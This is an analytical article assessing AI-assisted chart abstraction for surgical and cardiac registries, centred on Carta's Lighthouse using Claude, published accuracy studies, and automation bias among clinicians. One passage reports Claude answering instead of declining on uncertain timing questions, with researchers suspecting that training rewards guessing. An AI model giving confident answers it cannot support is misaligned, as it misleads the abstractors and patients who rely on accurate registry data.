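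Some NSQIP questions are difficult too. In *Inter-rater reliability of ACS-NSQIP colorectal procedure coding in Canada* (2024), Xiong, Spence and colleagues asked the program's Canadian reviewers to choose procedure codes for simulated bowel operations. Between them, the 44 who responded chose three to six different codes per case, and agreement ranged from 6.7 to 62.3 percent. NSQIP uses the code to estimate how risky an operation was, and for one case the predicted risk of a serious complication differed by 13.7 percentage points depending on the code. A hospital could do badly on this question and still report a high overall IRR, because the average also includes easy items such as the patient's age. With 150 answers per case, 98 percent agreement means an average of three disagreements in each.

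### How reliable NSQIP data was already

NSQIP reached this level of agreement long before large language models. Shiloach, Frencher and colleagues reported in *Toward Robust Information* (2010) that auditors disagreed with hospitals' abstractors on 3.15 percent of answers in 2005 and 1.56 percent in 2008. The number of variables with more than 5 percent disagreement fell from 26 to 2. The American College of Surgeons still reports an overall disagreement rate of about 2 percent. A hospital above 5 percent doesn't receive its risk-adjusted comparison with other hospitals.

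An IRR of 98 or 99 percent therefore fits the claim that Lighthouse maintains quality, but only weakly supports Anthropic's statement that the software improves it. Maintaining quality in half the time would still be an achievement.

Agreement rates also depend on who compares the charts and how the charts are chosen. NSQIP's auditors pick some charts at random and others because they look suspicious, such as one for a very sick patient with no reported complications. This is a harder test than a random sample. Hospitals also run their own checks. At Banner Health, whose abstraction contractor is the data company Health Catalyst, several abstractors review the same case and then discuss their differences. Health Catalyst's *Analytics Improves Abstraction Quality, Efficiency, and Inter-rater Reliability* reports 93 percent agreement across more than 23,000 variables. A tougher selection of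 cases or a stricter definition of a match would lower the score, so this result isn't necessarily worse than Carta's 99 percent.

Anthropic doesn't specify which kind of check produced the figure for the 14 hospitals. In another release, Carta Healthcare described 98 to 99 percent as the average "across all its clients". For the 14 hospitals, neither company has published how many cases the reviewers compared, how they chose them, or whether the second reviewer could see Claude's answer. Nor has either published the health system's reliability before Lighthouse or a breakdown of errors by type of question. The sample matters by Carta's own reasoning, since Dover argues that audits of only 10 percent of cases distort hospital rankings.

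Carta published somewhat better evidence in October 2026. It followed 11 NSQIP hospitals through the 2025 and 2026 audit cycles, reported accuracy above 99 percent in every data field, and said that accuracy improved as the hospitals used Lighthouse more. Results for each field are much more useful than one average, and two years of audits are better than one undated figure. But if one patient in 100 has a particular complication, a hospital that never reports it will still be 99 percent accurate in that field. Carta could address this by publishing how many of the complications found by auditors the hospitals had also reported. The improvement is also hard to attribute to the software alone, since abstractors may have learned from the first year's audit.

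### The skeptical abstractor and the time saved

The case study describes an experienced abstractor at the 14-hospital system who doubted that AI would meet her standards. She met with Carta's product team, told its engineers what looked wrong, and helped them refine the software. According to Anthropic, she now "trusts Lighthouse completely". She said, "Lighthouse doesn't replace my judgment, it enhances it."

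Many abstractors shared her doubts. In a Carta survey that HIT Consultant reported, 85 percent of abstractors believed AI could save time, effort and costs, but 69 percent worried about the quality of its data and the lack of human oversight. She changed her mind after using the tool closely, which is decent evidence that a skilled abstractor can find it helpful. She isn't a typical user, though, because she helped shape the product, and Anthropic chose her story for its marketing. Complete trust also has a downside, because the system relies on the abstractor to catch Claude's mistakes.

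For complex cases, she uses Lighthouse as a second check on complications and to catch details such as medications given after surgery. This may be safer than starting from Claude's draft, because an abstractor who reads the chart first forms her own view and can then look into any point where Claude's answer differs from hers. It probably saves less time, and the case study doesn't make clear which method produced the 90-minute figure.

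Carta also argues more broadly that nurses shouldn't spend their days hunting for lab values. Crowder, its head of engineering, told Anthropic that the software turned the company's clinicians "from manual data hunters into high-value validators". The argument is strongest where the abstractor has other useful work to do. NSQIP expects its abstractors to know about quality improvement and to teach colleagues, and an abstractor with more free time could investigate why infections are rising as well as count them. The reported savings average between five and eight hours a week at each of the 14 hospitals, which is enough for a modest project if managers let the abstractor keep the time. At the cardiovascular program that Miller described, the hospital ended up with a smaller team.

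The American College of Surgeons is planning a similar shift without Carta. It is working with Epic to collect registry data automatically, and about 70 percent of the hospitals in its quality programs use Epic's record system. The college's *Frequently Asked Questions about Clinical Data Strategy* describes a pilot in 2026 and wider availability in early 2027, with abstractors moving from repetitive tasks to cases that need clinical judgment. The college also wants to replace sampling with data on every operation. If it succeeds, the 14 hospitals will have far more than 22,000 cases to submit, and their abstractors may spend the saved hours on difficult questions in the additional records.

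## Carta's accuracy test on cardiac registries

The 98 to 99 percent accuracy in Carta's marketing is for records that abstractors have finished. In August 2026, Matheson and colleagues at Carta published a test of Claude's uncorrected answers. They found that 87 percent exactly matched the answer that two abstractors had settled on. The abstractors had agreed with each other on about 98 percent of the questions. The paper concludes that language models were far less accurate than people at this work.

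Carta's own employees and advisers wrote the paper, so a result this unflattering to the software is fairly credible. But the result isn't entirely against the company's interests, because Carta sells abstractors' work as well as software, and its chief executive has argued publicly against leaving abstraction to AI alone.

### How the test worked

The three-patient pilot behind the document sets took place at an academic medical center and used 168 questions from the NCDR registry for implanted heart devices such as defibrillators. The researchers published no accuracy figures for it.

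The main test, at a second academic center, used 25 patients and 232 questions from CathPCI, the NCDR registry for procedures in which a doctor threads a thin tube into the heart's arteries to look for or open a blockage. Every accuracy figure comes from this one hospital, although the paper's title calls the study "multi-site".

Claude worked from the hospital's records as they were kept, with repeated, scattered and sometimes contradictory notes. This is a more realistic test than the tidy written cases on which language models match experts. Two of Carta's abstractors, both certified for NCDR registries, answered the same questions separately and without seeing Claude's answers. They then discussed their disagreements until they agreed on one answer to each question. Their 9,430 answers became 4,715 consensus answers, 501 in the pilot and 4,214 in the main test. The main test covered only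 25 people, with about 169 questions each.

The paper doesn't list which questions went to Claude Sonnet 4.6 and which to the older and smaller Haiku 3.5, or report their results separately, so some of the errors may have come from Haiku.

### The results across all questions

Besides the 87 percent that matched exactly, 2 percent of Claude's answers matched partly, meaning they contained the consensus answer along with something else. Another 9 percent didn't match, and Claude declined to answer the remaining 1 percent, or 43 questions. These figures total 99 percent because of rounding. Matheson and colleagues counted partial matches as correct and put Claude's accuracy at 89.6 percent.

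On a 200-question form, 13 percent is 26 answers that don't exactly match the consensus. About 19 would be wrong, 4 or 5 would be partly right, and Claude would leave 2 blank. Two abstractors filling in the same form separately would differ on 4 questions.

The paper's abstract also gives a higher average of 91.5 percent, which covers only the 157 questions that Claude answered for at least 20 patients. The average across all 232 questions, weighted equally, was 84 percent, so the other 75 must have averaged about 68 percent. Those 75 apply to few patients, often because they depend on an earlier answer. For example, the question about the kind of instability applies only if the patient was unstable. The 68 percent figure is rough because each question has so few answers, but hospitals still have to answer these questions whenever they apply.

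### Six kinds of question

The abstractors sorted the questions into six categories, from the least ambiguous to those that needed the most clinical reasoning. They did this before seeing any of Claude's answers, so the results could not influence the categories. A second reviewer sorted a random tenth of the questions and chose the same category 92 percent of the time.

| Category | Number of questions | Example | Accuracy on the example | Average for the category |
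|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medication or event | 62 | Did the hospital prescribe aspirin at discharge? | 96% | 96.1% |
| Yes-or-no condition | 41 | Does the patient have high blood pressure? | 100% | 94.9% |
| Administrative | 18 | What is the patient's date of birth? | 100% | 93.7% |
| Lab result or measurement | 10 | What was the highest creatinine after the procedure? | 80% | 90.1% |
| Clinical interpretation | 22 | Was the patient's heart or circulation unstable? | 56% | 76.6% |
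| Event timing | 4 | When did the patient arrive at the hospital? | 20% | 62.0% |

Aspirin at discharge was one of the easier questions, despite the misleading evidence in the record. Claude was right for 22 of 23 patients. It did slightly worse on whether the patient had aspirin before the procedure, where it was right for 21 of 25.

As with surgical complications, high scores in the medication and event category may partly reflect how rare some of the events are. Matheson and colleagues don't report how many patients had each complication. Recall usually means the share of real cases that a system finds, but they calculate it as the share of correct answers among correct and declined answers, leaving out wrong ones. For weight, Claude gave 18 correct answers and 5 wrong ones and declined to answer twice, so the reported recall is 90 percent, or 18 out of 20. The study therefore can't show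 how many complications Claude would miss.

On yes-or-no questions, Claude was right about high blood pressure every time but about a previous heart attack only 68 percent of the time. The researchers point to records that don't distinguish a confirmed heart attack from one the patient merely reported. The registry's rule is also complicated. Under the American College of Cardiology's *CathPCI Registry Coder's Data Dictionary v5.1* (2026), the current coding manual, a patient whose only heart attack happened at the hospital that transferred her counts as a "no" unless that hospital treated it with bypass surgery or with a stent or similar procedure before the transfer.

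On the administrative questions, Claude always found the patient's last name but correctly named the admitting doctor for only 12 of 25 patients. Under the manual, each hospital decides which doctor counts as the admitting one, so Claude may well have copied a real doctor's name accurately but picked the wrong doctor.

Measurements are harder to report correctly when the question involves a time window. Claude correctly reported creatinine, a blood test of kidney function, from before the procedure for 20 of 22 patients. For the period after the procedure, the registry requires the highest value within five days, or up to the next procedure or discharge if that comes sooner. Claude reported this correctly for 16 of 20 patients.

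Most of the drop in accuracy comes between the first four categories and the last two, though Matheson and colleagues describe a steady decline across all six. The first four each average between 90 and 96 percent, and the last two average 77 and 62 percent. The 62 percent average is based on only four questions, and it would be 76 percent without the one about arrival time. Clinical interpretation would rise from 77 to 80 percent without its lowest-scoring question. The study supports a division between finding a fact and reaching a judgment much better than it supports the exact order of the six categories.

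### Why the harder questions went wrong

Claude did worst at identifying why the patient came to the catheterization lab, matching the consensus for 3 of 25 patients. The registry lists 17 possible reasons, and abstractors can select several at once, though some combinations aren't allowed. To choose between two of the reasons, the abstractor has to combine the symptoms, heart tracing, blood tests and timing to work out whether a heart attack or similar emergency began more or less than 24 hours before the patient reached the lab. Claude could read each of these correctly and still choose the wrong option. Some failures may also come from the scoring, because the paper doesn't explain how answers were scored when a patient had two correct reasons and Claude gave only one.

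The American College of Cardiology asks for the date and time the patient arrived, in hours and minutes, but its entry for this question doesn't specify which document to trust. The ambulance crew, the triage nurse and the ward may each have written down a different time. Claude matched the consensus for 5 of 25 patients. The paper mentions no allowance for small differences, so an answer five minutes off may have counted the same as one a day off.

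Claude's trouble was probably in choosing between times, since language models can read a date well enough. *Who Fails Where?* (2026), a study of ultrasound reports on endometriosis, found that the model was most accurate on dates, at 97.3 percent, when it had a single report to read. It scored only 77.3 percent on questions where it had to match a description to one of a fixed set of categories, which is close to Claude's average on clinical interpretation.

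Matheson and colleagues think the hard questions are more likely to involve conflicting records that a careful reader can resolve than to have no single right answer, because their two abstractors rarely disagreed. Their figures support this for the hard questions as a group. Claude failed on 163 of the 629 answers in the last two categories. The abstractors disagreed on only about 84 answers in the whole test, so even if all of those were in the last two categories, they would have disagreed about half as often as Claude failed. Anthropic hinted that some questions may have no single right answer when it remarked that three abstractors can give different but defensible answers on one cardiac case.

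The argument is weaker for the two worst questions, on arrival time and the reason for the visit. Together they account for only 50 answers, so the abstractors could have disagreed on all 50 and still agreed 98 percent of the time overall. The researchers didn't record agreement by category, which they acknowledge is an important gap.

Claude received a chosen set of documents for each question so that irrelevant material in the record would not distort the comparison between categories. This worked only partly, because 111 of the 161 questions whose document sets the paper lists got a broad set that included progress notes, nursing notes, consultations and discharge summaries. Three of the four timing questions came with the entire record, so they differed from the others in the amount of text as well as the reasoning they needed. Claude still did well on procedure start times, which suggests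 that it can handle a long record when the documents agree. There was no comparison run, so it is unknown how much restricting the documents improved accuracy.

### Why Claude answered when it should have declined

Claude rarely declined to answer, even where declining would have helped most. On the four timing questions in the table, it answered all 100 times and was wrong 38 times. It did better when asked whether doctors planned bypass surgery after discharge, declining for 6 of 24 patients and answering correctly for 17 of the other 18. An abstractor can work with answers like these because the blanks show her which cases to check.

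Matheson and colleagues suspect training is the cause. If training rewards right answers but not admitting doubt, guessing is the better strategy for the model. They suggest asking the model the same question several times and measuring how much its answers vary. If Claude gave a different arrival time on each try, the software could send the question to a person. This wouldn't catch a mistake that Claude repeats every time, such as using the time the triage nurse recorded when the registry requires an earlier one.

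They also propose using human agreement in training. On questions where abstractors usually agree, training would push a model to read more carefully and compare more sources. On questions where abstractors often differ, it would reward the model for giving a range of defensible answers. This would require agreement rates for individual questions, and the study didn't collect those rates.

### Could the abstractors have been wrong?

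The 98 percent figure is how often two abstractors agreed with each other, while the 87 percent figure is how often Claude matched the answer they settled on together. When two abstractors disagree and then adopt one of their two answers, only one of them was wrong, so each would match the consensus about 99 percent of the time and miss about 2 questions on the 200-question form.

That score is too high because the abstractors wrote the answer key, so any mistakes they shared were counted as correct. It would have been fairer to compare Claude with a third abstractor who had no part in the consensus.

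Outside audits suggest that a third abstractor would score lower. The American College of Cardiology's *NCDR Data Quality Program 2020 Review* (2022) reports that independent auditors recheck selected questions at a random 7 to 10 percent of the hospitals in each registry. Depending on the registry, the auditors' answers matched the hospitals' an average of 90 to 95 percent of the time and matched each other's 93 to 99 percent of the time. Claude's 89.6 percent is just below the hospitals' range, but the audits may concentrate on harder questions, so the comparison doesn't show that Claude is as good as a typical hospital abstractor. Still, two certified abstractors from the same company probably agree more often than two from different organizations would, so the gap between Claude and ordinary registry data is probably smaller than the test's 26 answers against 4.

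Scoring answers against a consensus can also count a correct answer as wrong. The closest example comes from a registry for hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a disease that thickens the heart muscle. HCPLive's *AI Model Outperforms Clinicians in HCM Registry Data Extraction* reports that an AI system called RECTIFIER and three physicians each answered 423 questions about 44 patients. The physicians agreed with each other 97.1 percent of the time. A cardiologist reviewed the 1,001 cases where RECTIFIER disagreed with their consensus, without knowing which answer was whose, and chose RECTIFIER's in 544. Alexander Blood, who presented the study, runs a company in this field, but the blinding makes the result fairly convincing.

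Those 544 answers were 2.9 percent of all the answers in the cardiomyopathy study. If Carta's consensus were wrong equally often, and Claude were right in every such case, Claude's accuracy would rise from 89.6 to 92.5 percent, still well below the abstractors'. The cardiomyopathy study therefore does not show that half of Claude's errors were correct.

Two other studies found mistakes in human answer keys. In *Note-Level Phenotyping of Multiple-Sclerosis Notes by a Large Language Model*, Hier, Srinivasula and Carrithers (2026) reviewed 83 symptoms that GPT-5.2 had reported and the key had not, and judged 45 of them likely valid. Their review started from evidence the model supplied, so it may have favored the model. One of the two annotators also settled all the disputes, which the researchers list as a possible source of bias. Carta's abstractors also settled their own disagreements.

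In *Beyond human gold standards*, a study of clinical trial abstracts, at least four language models gave answers that differed from 88 of the human labels, and the researchers changed 38 of those labels to match the models' answers. The two human reviewers had initially disagreed on most of the 88. Carta's abstractors initially disagreed on only about 84 answers, while Claude's answers differed from the consensus about 400 times. Most of those differences must therefore involve answers that both abstractors reached independently, which makes it less likely that Claude was right. A third abstractor could settle which answers were right by rereading the roughly 400 cases without knowing which answer was Claude's.

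### From Claude's draft to the finished record

An abstractor can still turn a weak draft into a good record. In a June release carried by TMCnet (2026), Carta claimed an inter-rater reliability (IRR) above 98 percent for its hybrid workflow. On the 200-question form, Claude would get about 21 answers wrong or leave them blank. To bring that down to 4, or 2 percent of the form, the abstractor would have to fix 17 of them, about four in five.

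The study didn't test whether abstractors can do this. Nobody corrected Claude's answers, and the abstractors never saw them. It also didn't measure time, so it can't show whether checking Claude's work is faster than starting from scratch.

The test provides a useful baseline for judging the marketing. Carta's abstractors reached about 98 percent agreement without help from Claude, so the advertised IRR is no better than what skilled people already achieve in cardiac registries, as in NSQIP. A hospital that already has skilled abstractors would be buying Lighthouse to save time.

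The live software, Lighthouse, may also produce better drafts than the tested setup did. Its prompts include procedure times and abstractors' corrections, which the study's short prompt lacked, and Anthropic describes a second phase that the study doesn't mention. These additions could help most with conflicting documents, where Claude did worst. Neither company has published how accurate Lighthouse's drafts are before an abstractor checks them.

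Abstractors could use the detailed results to do that checking more efficiently. Among the 157 questions with enough answers, the 18 on which Claude scored below 80 percent accounted for just over half of its failures. An abstractor could answer those 18 from the chart herself and check Claude's drafts on the rest.

Carta would need to make such a list separately for each registry. *Who Fails Where?* recommends a similar split for ultrasound reports, with software checking the reliable fields, including dates, and people checking the ones that need interpretation. If Carta copied that rule for CathPCI, people would review arrival times only when an automatic check flagged them, but Claude got arrival times wrong for 20 of 25 patients.

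## Tests of AI-assisted chart abstraction at other hospitals

Carta's study did not establish whether someone who checks AI answers does better than someone who works alone. A small trial at Mount Sinai, a health system in New York, compared the two. In *Cutting chart-review time and improving database accuracy in inflammatory bowel disease*, Neuse, Janssen and colleagues (2026) had two residents, a fellow and a medical student fill in a research database on bowel disease and cancer. Each reviewed ten patients by hand and ten by correcting answers from MedGemma 3, an open model from Google. The records had a median of 279 notes per patient. For each suggested answer, the reviewer could open the source note with the relevant passage highlighted.

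### Faster and more accurate, with four reviewers

The median time per patient fell from 9.4 minutes by hand to 3.6 minutes with the model's help. The typical saving was 5.3 minutes (95 percent confidence interval 3.7 to 6.5). Accuracy rose from 68 percent (142 of 207 answers) to 89 percent (185 of 207), a gain of about 21 percentage points. The confidence interval for that gain is 10 to 32 points in the paper's text and 7.5 to 31.5 in a figure caption, both well above zero.

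Most of the clear time savings came from faster searching. Finding the date of diagnosis took about 65 seconds by hand and 13 seconds with AI. Smoking history, which is usually easy to find, took about as long either way. Neuse and colleagues suggest that a reviewer working by hand under time pressure may stop at the first plausible answer or overlook a mention, which would also explain the lower accuracy of manual review.

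With only four reviewers, one unusually careful or careless person could change the result a lot, and the confidence intervals probably understate that risk. A single clinician wrote the answer key. The researchers also left out questions with fewer than four recorded answers, so the trial can't show how the reviewers handled rare findings.

The trial also lacks a score for the model's unedited answers to the same 207 questions. In a separate test, MedGemma averaged 69 percent across 12 questions, including three scored as zero because the model found none of the recorded values. It averaged 92 percent on the other nine. The clinicians' corrections may therefore have added little to the model's answers in the assisted reviews.

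### A 90 percent time saving on five numbers

Schwartz, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Clinical Data Abstraction From Electronic Health Records*, reported a larger saving, of more than 90 percent, on a much easier task. They gave Microsoft Copilot selected notes on 26 patients who had received low-dose radiation for arthritis. Copilot had to find five numbers per patient (a pain score at three points in time and an improvement score at two of them), compared with more than 150 variables for an NSQIP case.

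Two reviewers also abstracted the scores independently and settled their differences by discussion. Copilot's unedited answers matched theirs on 72 of 78 pain scores (92 percent, confidence interval 84 to 96) and 49 of 52 improvement scores (94 percent, confidence interval 84 to 98). The nine mismatches were all small, such as a pain score off by one or two points. None of Copilot's scores were made up, and it found one that the reviewers had at first missed.

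Abstraction by hand took about 30 minutes per patient, including time to double-check the values. With Copilot it took two or three minutes, including a few seconds of what the researchers call light verification. Nobody corrected Copilot's answers before the researchers scored them, so the accuracy results are for unchecked answers, even though the times include some checking. An abstractor who opened every source passage would save less time.

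### Grading complications after liver surgery

Surgical registries require harder judgments than these, including how serious a complication was. In *Zero-Shot Classification of Postoperative Complications From Real-World Discharge Letters*, Warmer, Arzideh and colleagues (2026) tested six models on this at a German university hospital. The models read discharge letters written after liver operations and graded complications on the Clavien-Dindo scale, which runs from no complication to death and depends mainly on the treatment the patient needed. Four open models graded all 650 cases, while GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro graded only 50.

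A senior surgeon supplied the correct grades, using only the same letters. The open models matched the surgeon's grade exactly in 75 to 78 percent of cases. On the 50 cases that all six models graded, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro each scored 78 percent, while the open models scored between 60 and 70 percent.

When the open models only had to separate minor complications from major ones, they were right 93 or 94 percent of the time, though always answering "minor" would have been right 85 percent of the time. The models found about nine in ten of the major complications, but roughly a quarter of the cases they called major were minor.

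Some of the apparent errors may be reasonable differences of opinion. A second surgeon graded 65 of the cases and agreed with the first at a kappa of 0.75. On those cases, the open models' kappa with the first surgeon ranged from 0.54 to 0.66.

The largest errors mostly involved judgment. In 41 cases, at least one open model was off by three or more grades. In ten of these, a model counted an intensive care stay as a life-threatening complication, although the patient was being monitored and needed no further treatment there. Seven others depended on whether a bile duct procedure after surgery was a complication or part of the planned cancer treatment. Longer letters also led to more errors, with each additional 1,000 characters reducing an open model's odds of choosing the right grade by 10 to 17 percent.

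A majority vote among the four models made 14 of these large errors, which is no better than the best two models alone, which made 12 and 13. The other two made 23 each. Warmer and colleagues report that the vote cut large errors from 41 to 14, but the 41 counts every case that any of the four models got badly wrong.

### Sepsis reporting in San Diego since 2024

The University of California San Diego tested AI abstraction and now uses it. *Large Language Models for More Efficient Reporting of Hospital Quality Measures* (Boussina, Krishnamoorthy and colleagues, 2024) describes software that automated abstraction for SEP-1, a Medicare measure. SEP-1 records whether hospitals give patients with severe sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, the required tests and treatment on time. Abstracting one case takes up to 63 steps, and a mistake in one can change the result. The software applied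 fixed rules to data such as lab results and used a small open model to answer questions about the notes.

The researchers tested it on 100 cases that the hospital had already reported. In 90 of them, the software agreed with the original abstraction on whether the case passed, failed or fell outside the measure, with a kappa of 0.82. A physician reviewed the other ten and judged the software correct in four. The human abstractors had overlooked a documented infection in two of those and a sign of organ failure in the other two. The software's mistakes included treating palliative radiation as a decision to give comfort care only. Three others came from data it had not received, such as some blood pressure readings.

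That study did not test whether abstractors work better with the software. *Medical Record Abstraction for Quality Improvement in Sepsis Care Using Artificial Intelligence* (Boussina, Allison and colleagues, 2026) reports that the health system has since replaced its outside contractor with AI and human review, but cites only unpublished data on the change.

Their own trial tested what a hospital can do with faster abstraction by randomly assigning 66 emergency physicians to two groups. One group received feedback on each sepsis case when the patient left the hospital. The other received feedback usually three or four months later, and only on the 20 cases a month that the health system reports to Medicare. Physicians with fast feedback met the measure in 82.9 percent of cases, compared with 70.1 percent for the others. The estimated difference was 13 percentage points, with a confidence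 interval of 2.5 to 23.4.

Most of the improvement came from a step on intravenous fluids, which a doctor can satisfy by documenting a good reason to give less than the full amount. The share of patients who received the full amount did not differ significantly between the groups, and neither did deaths. The feedback may therefore have improved the doctors' notes more than the treatment they gave.

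The trial is weaker evidence about human checking. Three experts reviewed every eligible case and agreed with the software 92 percent of the time, but the researchers don't report whether the experts reached their own answers before seeing the software's. If the experts saw its answers first, some of that agreement may have come from deferring to it.

### How often clinicians accept a wrong suggestion

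Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it. The clearest measurement of it in *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, comes from an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust them, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80 to 20 percent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82 to 46 percent among very experienced ones.

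A 2025 simulation tested how well 20 primary care doctors corrected AI-written drafts, a task closer to an abstractor's job. The doctors reviewed replies to 18 patient messages, and four of the replies contained factual errors or potentially harmful omissions. For each flawed reply, 13 to 15 of the doctors failed to fix the problem adequately, according to epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025). The doctors sent 35 to 45 percent of the flawed replies without any edits, and three quarters of the doctors considered the drafts safe. Medical Economics reported that all but one doctor sent at least one reply with an error.

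Lighthouse could not reach its advertised reliability if abstractors missed errors this often. On the 200-question cardiac form, Claude would get about 19 answers wrong. If abstractors missed 65 to 75 percent of those errors, 12 to 14 would remain, and the finished record would be about 93 or 94 percent accurate. Abstractors should catch many more errors than a doctor trying to get through messages quickly, because checking answers is their main job and they know that auditors may review their work.

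Obvious errors are easier to catch. In the study *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* (2025), one AI draft described a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six doctors who worked from the draft removed the false statement, and the least experienced left it in.

People also defer to software more when its answers are hard to check, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review. An explanation from the software doesn't reliably prevent this and can increase trust in a wrong answer. Lighthouse's citations are probably better protection than its explanations, since an abstractor can open the cited note and see whether it supports the answer.

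*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (2026) reports a trial in real clinics that found no sign that doctors had copied a chatbot's assessments into their notes. A classifier could barely distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who didn't. This is reassuring about doctors who write their own notes, but it may not apply to Carta's abstractors, who start with a proposed answer to each question and can accept it unchanged.

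Careful correction also takes time. Researchers at Dartmouth studied 146,000 online conversations between patients and their doctors and tested AI-written replies, including some by Claude. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) warns that fixing mistakes can use up time the drafts were supposed to save. A hospital that pays for Lighthouse to save hours therefore has a reason to encourage quick checks, which are the most likely to miss errors.

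Counting edits won't show whether this is happening. As *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* (2026) points out, reviewers may make few changes because the model is accurate or because they aren't looking closely. Carta could find out by putting known errors into a small share of drafts, counting how many its abstractors catch, and correcting any they miss before submission.

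### Errors a citation shows and errors it hides

If Claude reports that the hospital prescribed aspirin at discharge but cites a record of a tablet given on the ward, an abstractor who opens the citation can see the mistake. She could also catch many of the judgment errors in the liver study, because a passage about monitoring in intensive care doesn't show that the patient's life was in danger. The models in that study quoted a passage for each grade, but nobody checked whether the quotations were accurate.

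If Claude reports that a patient never had a heart attack, there may be no passage to cite. One line in a consultation note from years earlier could contradict that answer, and to find it the abstractor would have to search the record, which is the work the software was supposed to save her.

The Mount Sinai system had an extreme form of this problem. Reviewers could correct the values the model found, but if it missed a value, that value was "invisible to the annotator" and they had no direct way to add it. Neuse and colleagues recommend changing this.

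Omissions also seem to be more common than inventions when models write clinical notes. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cites an evaluation of 12,999 sentences that found an omission rate of 3.45 percent and a hallucination rate of 1.47 percent. In the emergency department study, an audit of 50 drafts found six omissions and the one invented treatment. Most of those omissions were probably minor, because doctors writing by hand left out the same items 58 percent of the time. Omissions matter more in a registry, which needs an answer to every question for every patient.

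People also miss things, such as the infections in San Diego and the pain score in the arthritis study. An abstractor who reads the record first and then compares her answers with the model's may catch omissions by either. The skeptical abstractor at Carta's 14-hospital customer works this way on complex cases. This takes longer than checking a draft, so it makes most sense for questions where a missed event would matter most, such as those about complications. Patients the Texas screening software misses are harder to protect, because no clinician reads all of their records.

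### What clinical experts need from the software

*"I Know Where to Look," But Does the LLM?* (Sivaraman, Turnham and colleagues, 2026) describes an eight-month project to build an abstraction tool called Libretto with nine clinical researchers, most of whom study cancer. The researchers used it for 14 tasks, such as finding the stage of a patient's cancer, and ran into obstacles on 12 of them. They especially valued being able to jump from an answer to the highlighted text in the source note, which one said "makes it easy to verify".

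They also wanted the software to prioritize reliable sources. In a pathology report, for example, one researcher would take the cancer's stage from the diagnosis section and ignore an older stage in the clinical history. Dates were hard to interpret because doctors write phrases such as "six months ago". To decide whether a cancer had returned, the researchers had to compare scans, biopsies and doctors' notes, but Libretto extracted answers from separate pieces of text without combining them.

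The experts were poor judges of which questions would be hard for a model. One expected cancer stage to be simple and a doctor's reasons for a treatment to be difficult. The model summarized reasons well, but stage was among the hardest questions because it can change over time and doctors record it in different ways. This is another reason to use measured error rates, rather than abstractors' expectations, to choose which answers need the closest review.

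Libretto also lacked a quick way to measure accuracy. One researcher checked five patients at a time, revised the instructions until the answers looked right, and then ran them on 100. This is a sensible way to find problems, but the final five patients are too few to show how often the model will be wrong on the rest. The researchers wanted to test the model on unusual patients, such as someone whose cancer had progressed from stage 2 to stage 4, but Libretto couldn't search for them.

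### What applies to experienced abstractors

The Mount Sinai time saving probably carries over in part to registry work, especially for questions that require searching many notes. Experienced abstractors may save less time because they already know where to look. The accuracy gain is much less likely to carry over. Mount Sinai's reviewers scored 68 percent by hand, so they had a lot of room to improve, while Carta's abstractors agreed with each other 98 percent of the time without AI. A draft from Claude can do little to raise the Carta abstractors' accuracy and could lower it if they accept its mistakes. The mammogram results suggest that experience would reduce this risk but not remove it.

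The test closest to registry work compared a model with registry staff but did not have them work together. *Large Language Models for Accurate Medical Chart Abstraction* (Zhong, Porto and colleagues, 2026) used 2,416 reports on stroke procedures at three hospitals. The staff, who had years of experience but no formal clinical training, had already answered eight questions about each procedure. The best of 22 open models matched their answers about 95 percent of the time. Two senior stroke physicians and four medical students then reviewed 20 disagreements per question, with the physicians' votes counting most.

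| Question | Model correct | Staff correct |
|---|---|---|
| Did the patient receive a clot-dissolving drug? | 100% | 0% |
| How severe was the stroke? | 95% | 5% |
| How well did blood flow return? | 90% | 5% |
| Did doctors place a stent in a neck artery? | 80% | 20% |
| Did doctors widen a neck artery with a balloon? | 70% | 30% |
| Did doctors place a stent in a brain artery? | 50% | 50% |
| Did doctors widen a brain artery with a balloon? | 5% | 95% |

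The staff's poor results may partly reflect a comparison that favored the model. The staff had also used data tables that often contained details missing from the reports, but the reviewers judged each answer from the report alone, so an answer correctly taken from a table could count as wrong. The comparison of the 22 models also left out questions that the best model couldn't answer from the report, so it is a weak test for omissions.

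Even so, the results suggest that a model's draft could help experienced staff catch mistakes on well-defined questions, such as whether the patient received a clot-dissolving drug. But staff would need to rely on their own reading of the chart for balloon treatment of brain arteries, a less common procedure that doctors described in several ways, sometimes by naming only the device. The model usually missed this procedure even though the staff usually recognized it, so an abstractor who trusted the draft could replace a right answer with a wrong one.

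## Screening for undertreated heart patients at UTMB

At UTMB in Galveston, Qualified Health's software uses Claude to read the records of patients who are still under treatment and look for those with heart failure or valve disease whose care falls short of the guidelines. Cardiologists at UTMB's Sealy Heart and Vascular Institute review the names it finds. The idea predates the January announcements, as *UTMB Health AI Innovation Show and Tell* (McCaffrey, 2025) listed "Gaps of Care" among the hospital's uses for AI assistants and agents in May 2025.

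### Heart failure and valve disease

In heart failure, the heart can't pump enough blood to meet the body's needs, or can do so only under abnormally high pressure. Heart failure affects 1 to 3 percent of adults, and fewer than 60 percent of patients are alive five years after diagnosis, according to EMJ's *Updated Heart Failure Guidance* (2026).

Doctors classify the condition by ejection fraction, the share of blood in the heart's main pumping chamber that leaves with each beat. They usually measure it with an ultrasound scan called an echocardiogram. A healthy heart pumps out roughly 55 to 70 percent. For patients at 40 percent or below, the 2022 US guideline recommends four classes of drugs, according to McKnight's Senior Living. Cardiologists call the combination guideline-directed medical therapy (GDMT).

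| Drug class | What it does | Common reasons to stop or avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| ACE inhibitors and related drugs | Relax the blood vessels, so the heart pumps against less resistance | Cough, low blood pressure, worsening kidney function |
| Beta-blockers | Slow the heart and protect it from stress hormones | Asthma or chronic lung disease, low blood pressure, slow heart rhythm, fatigue |
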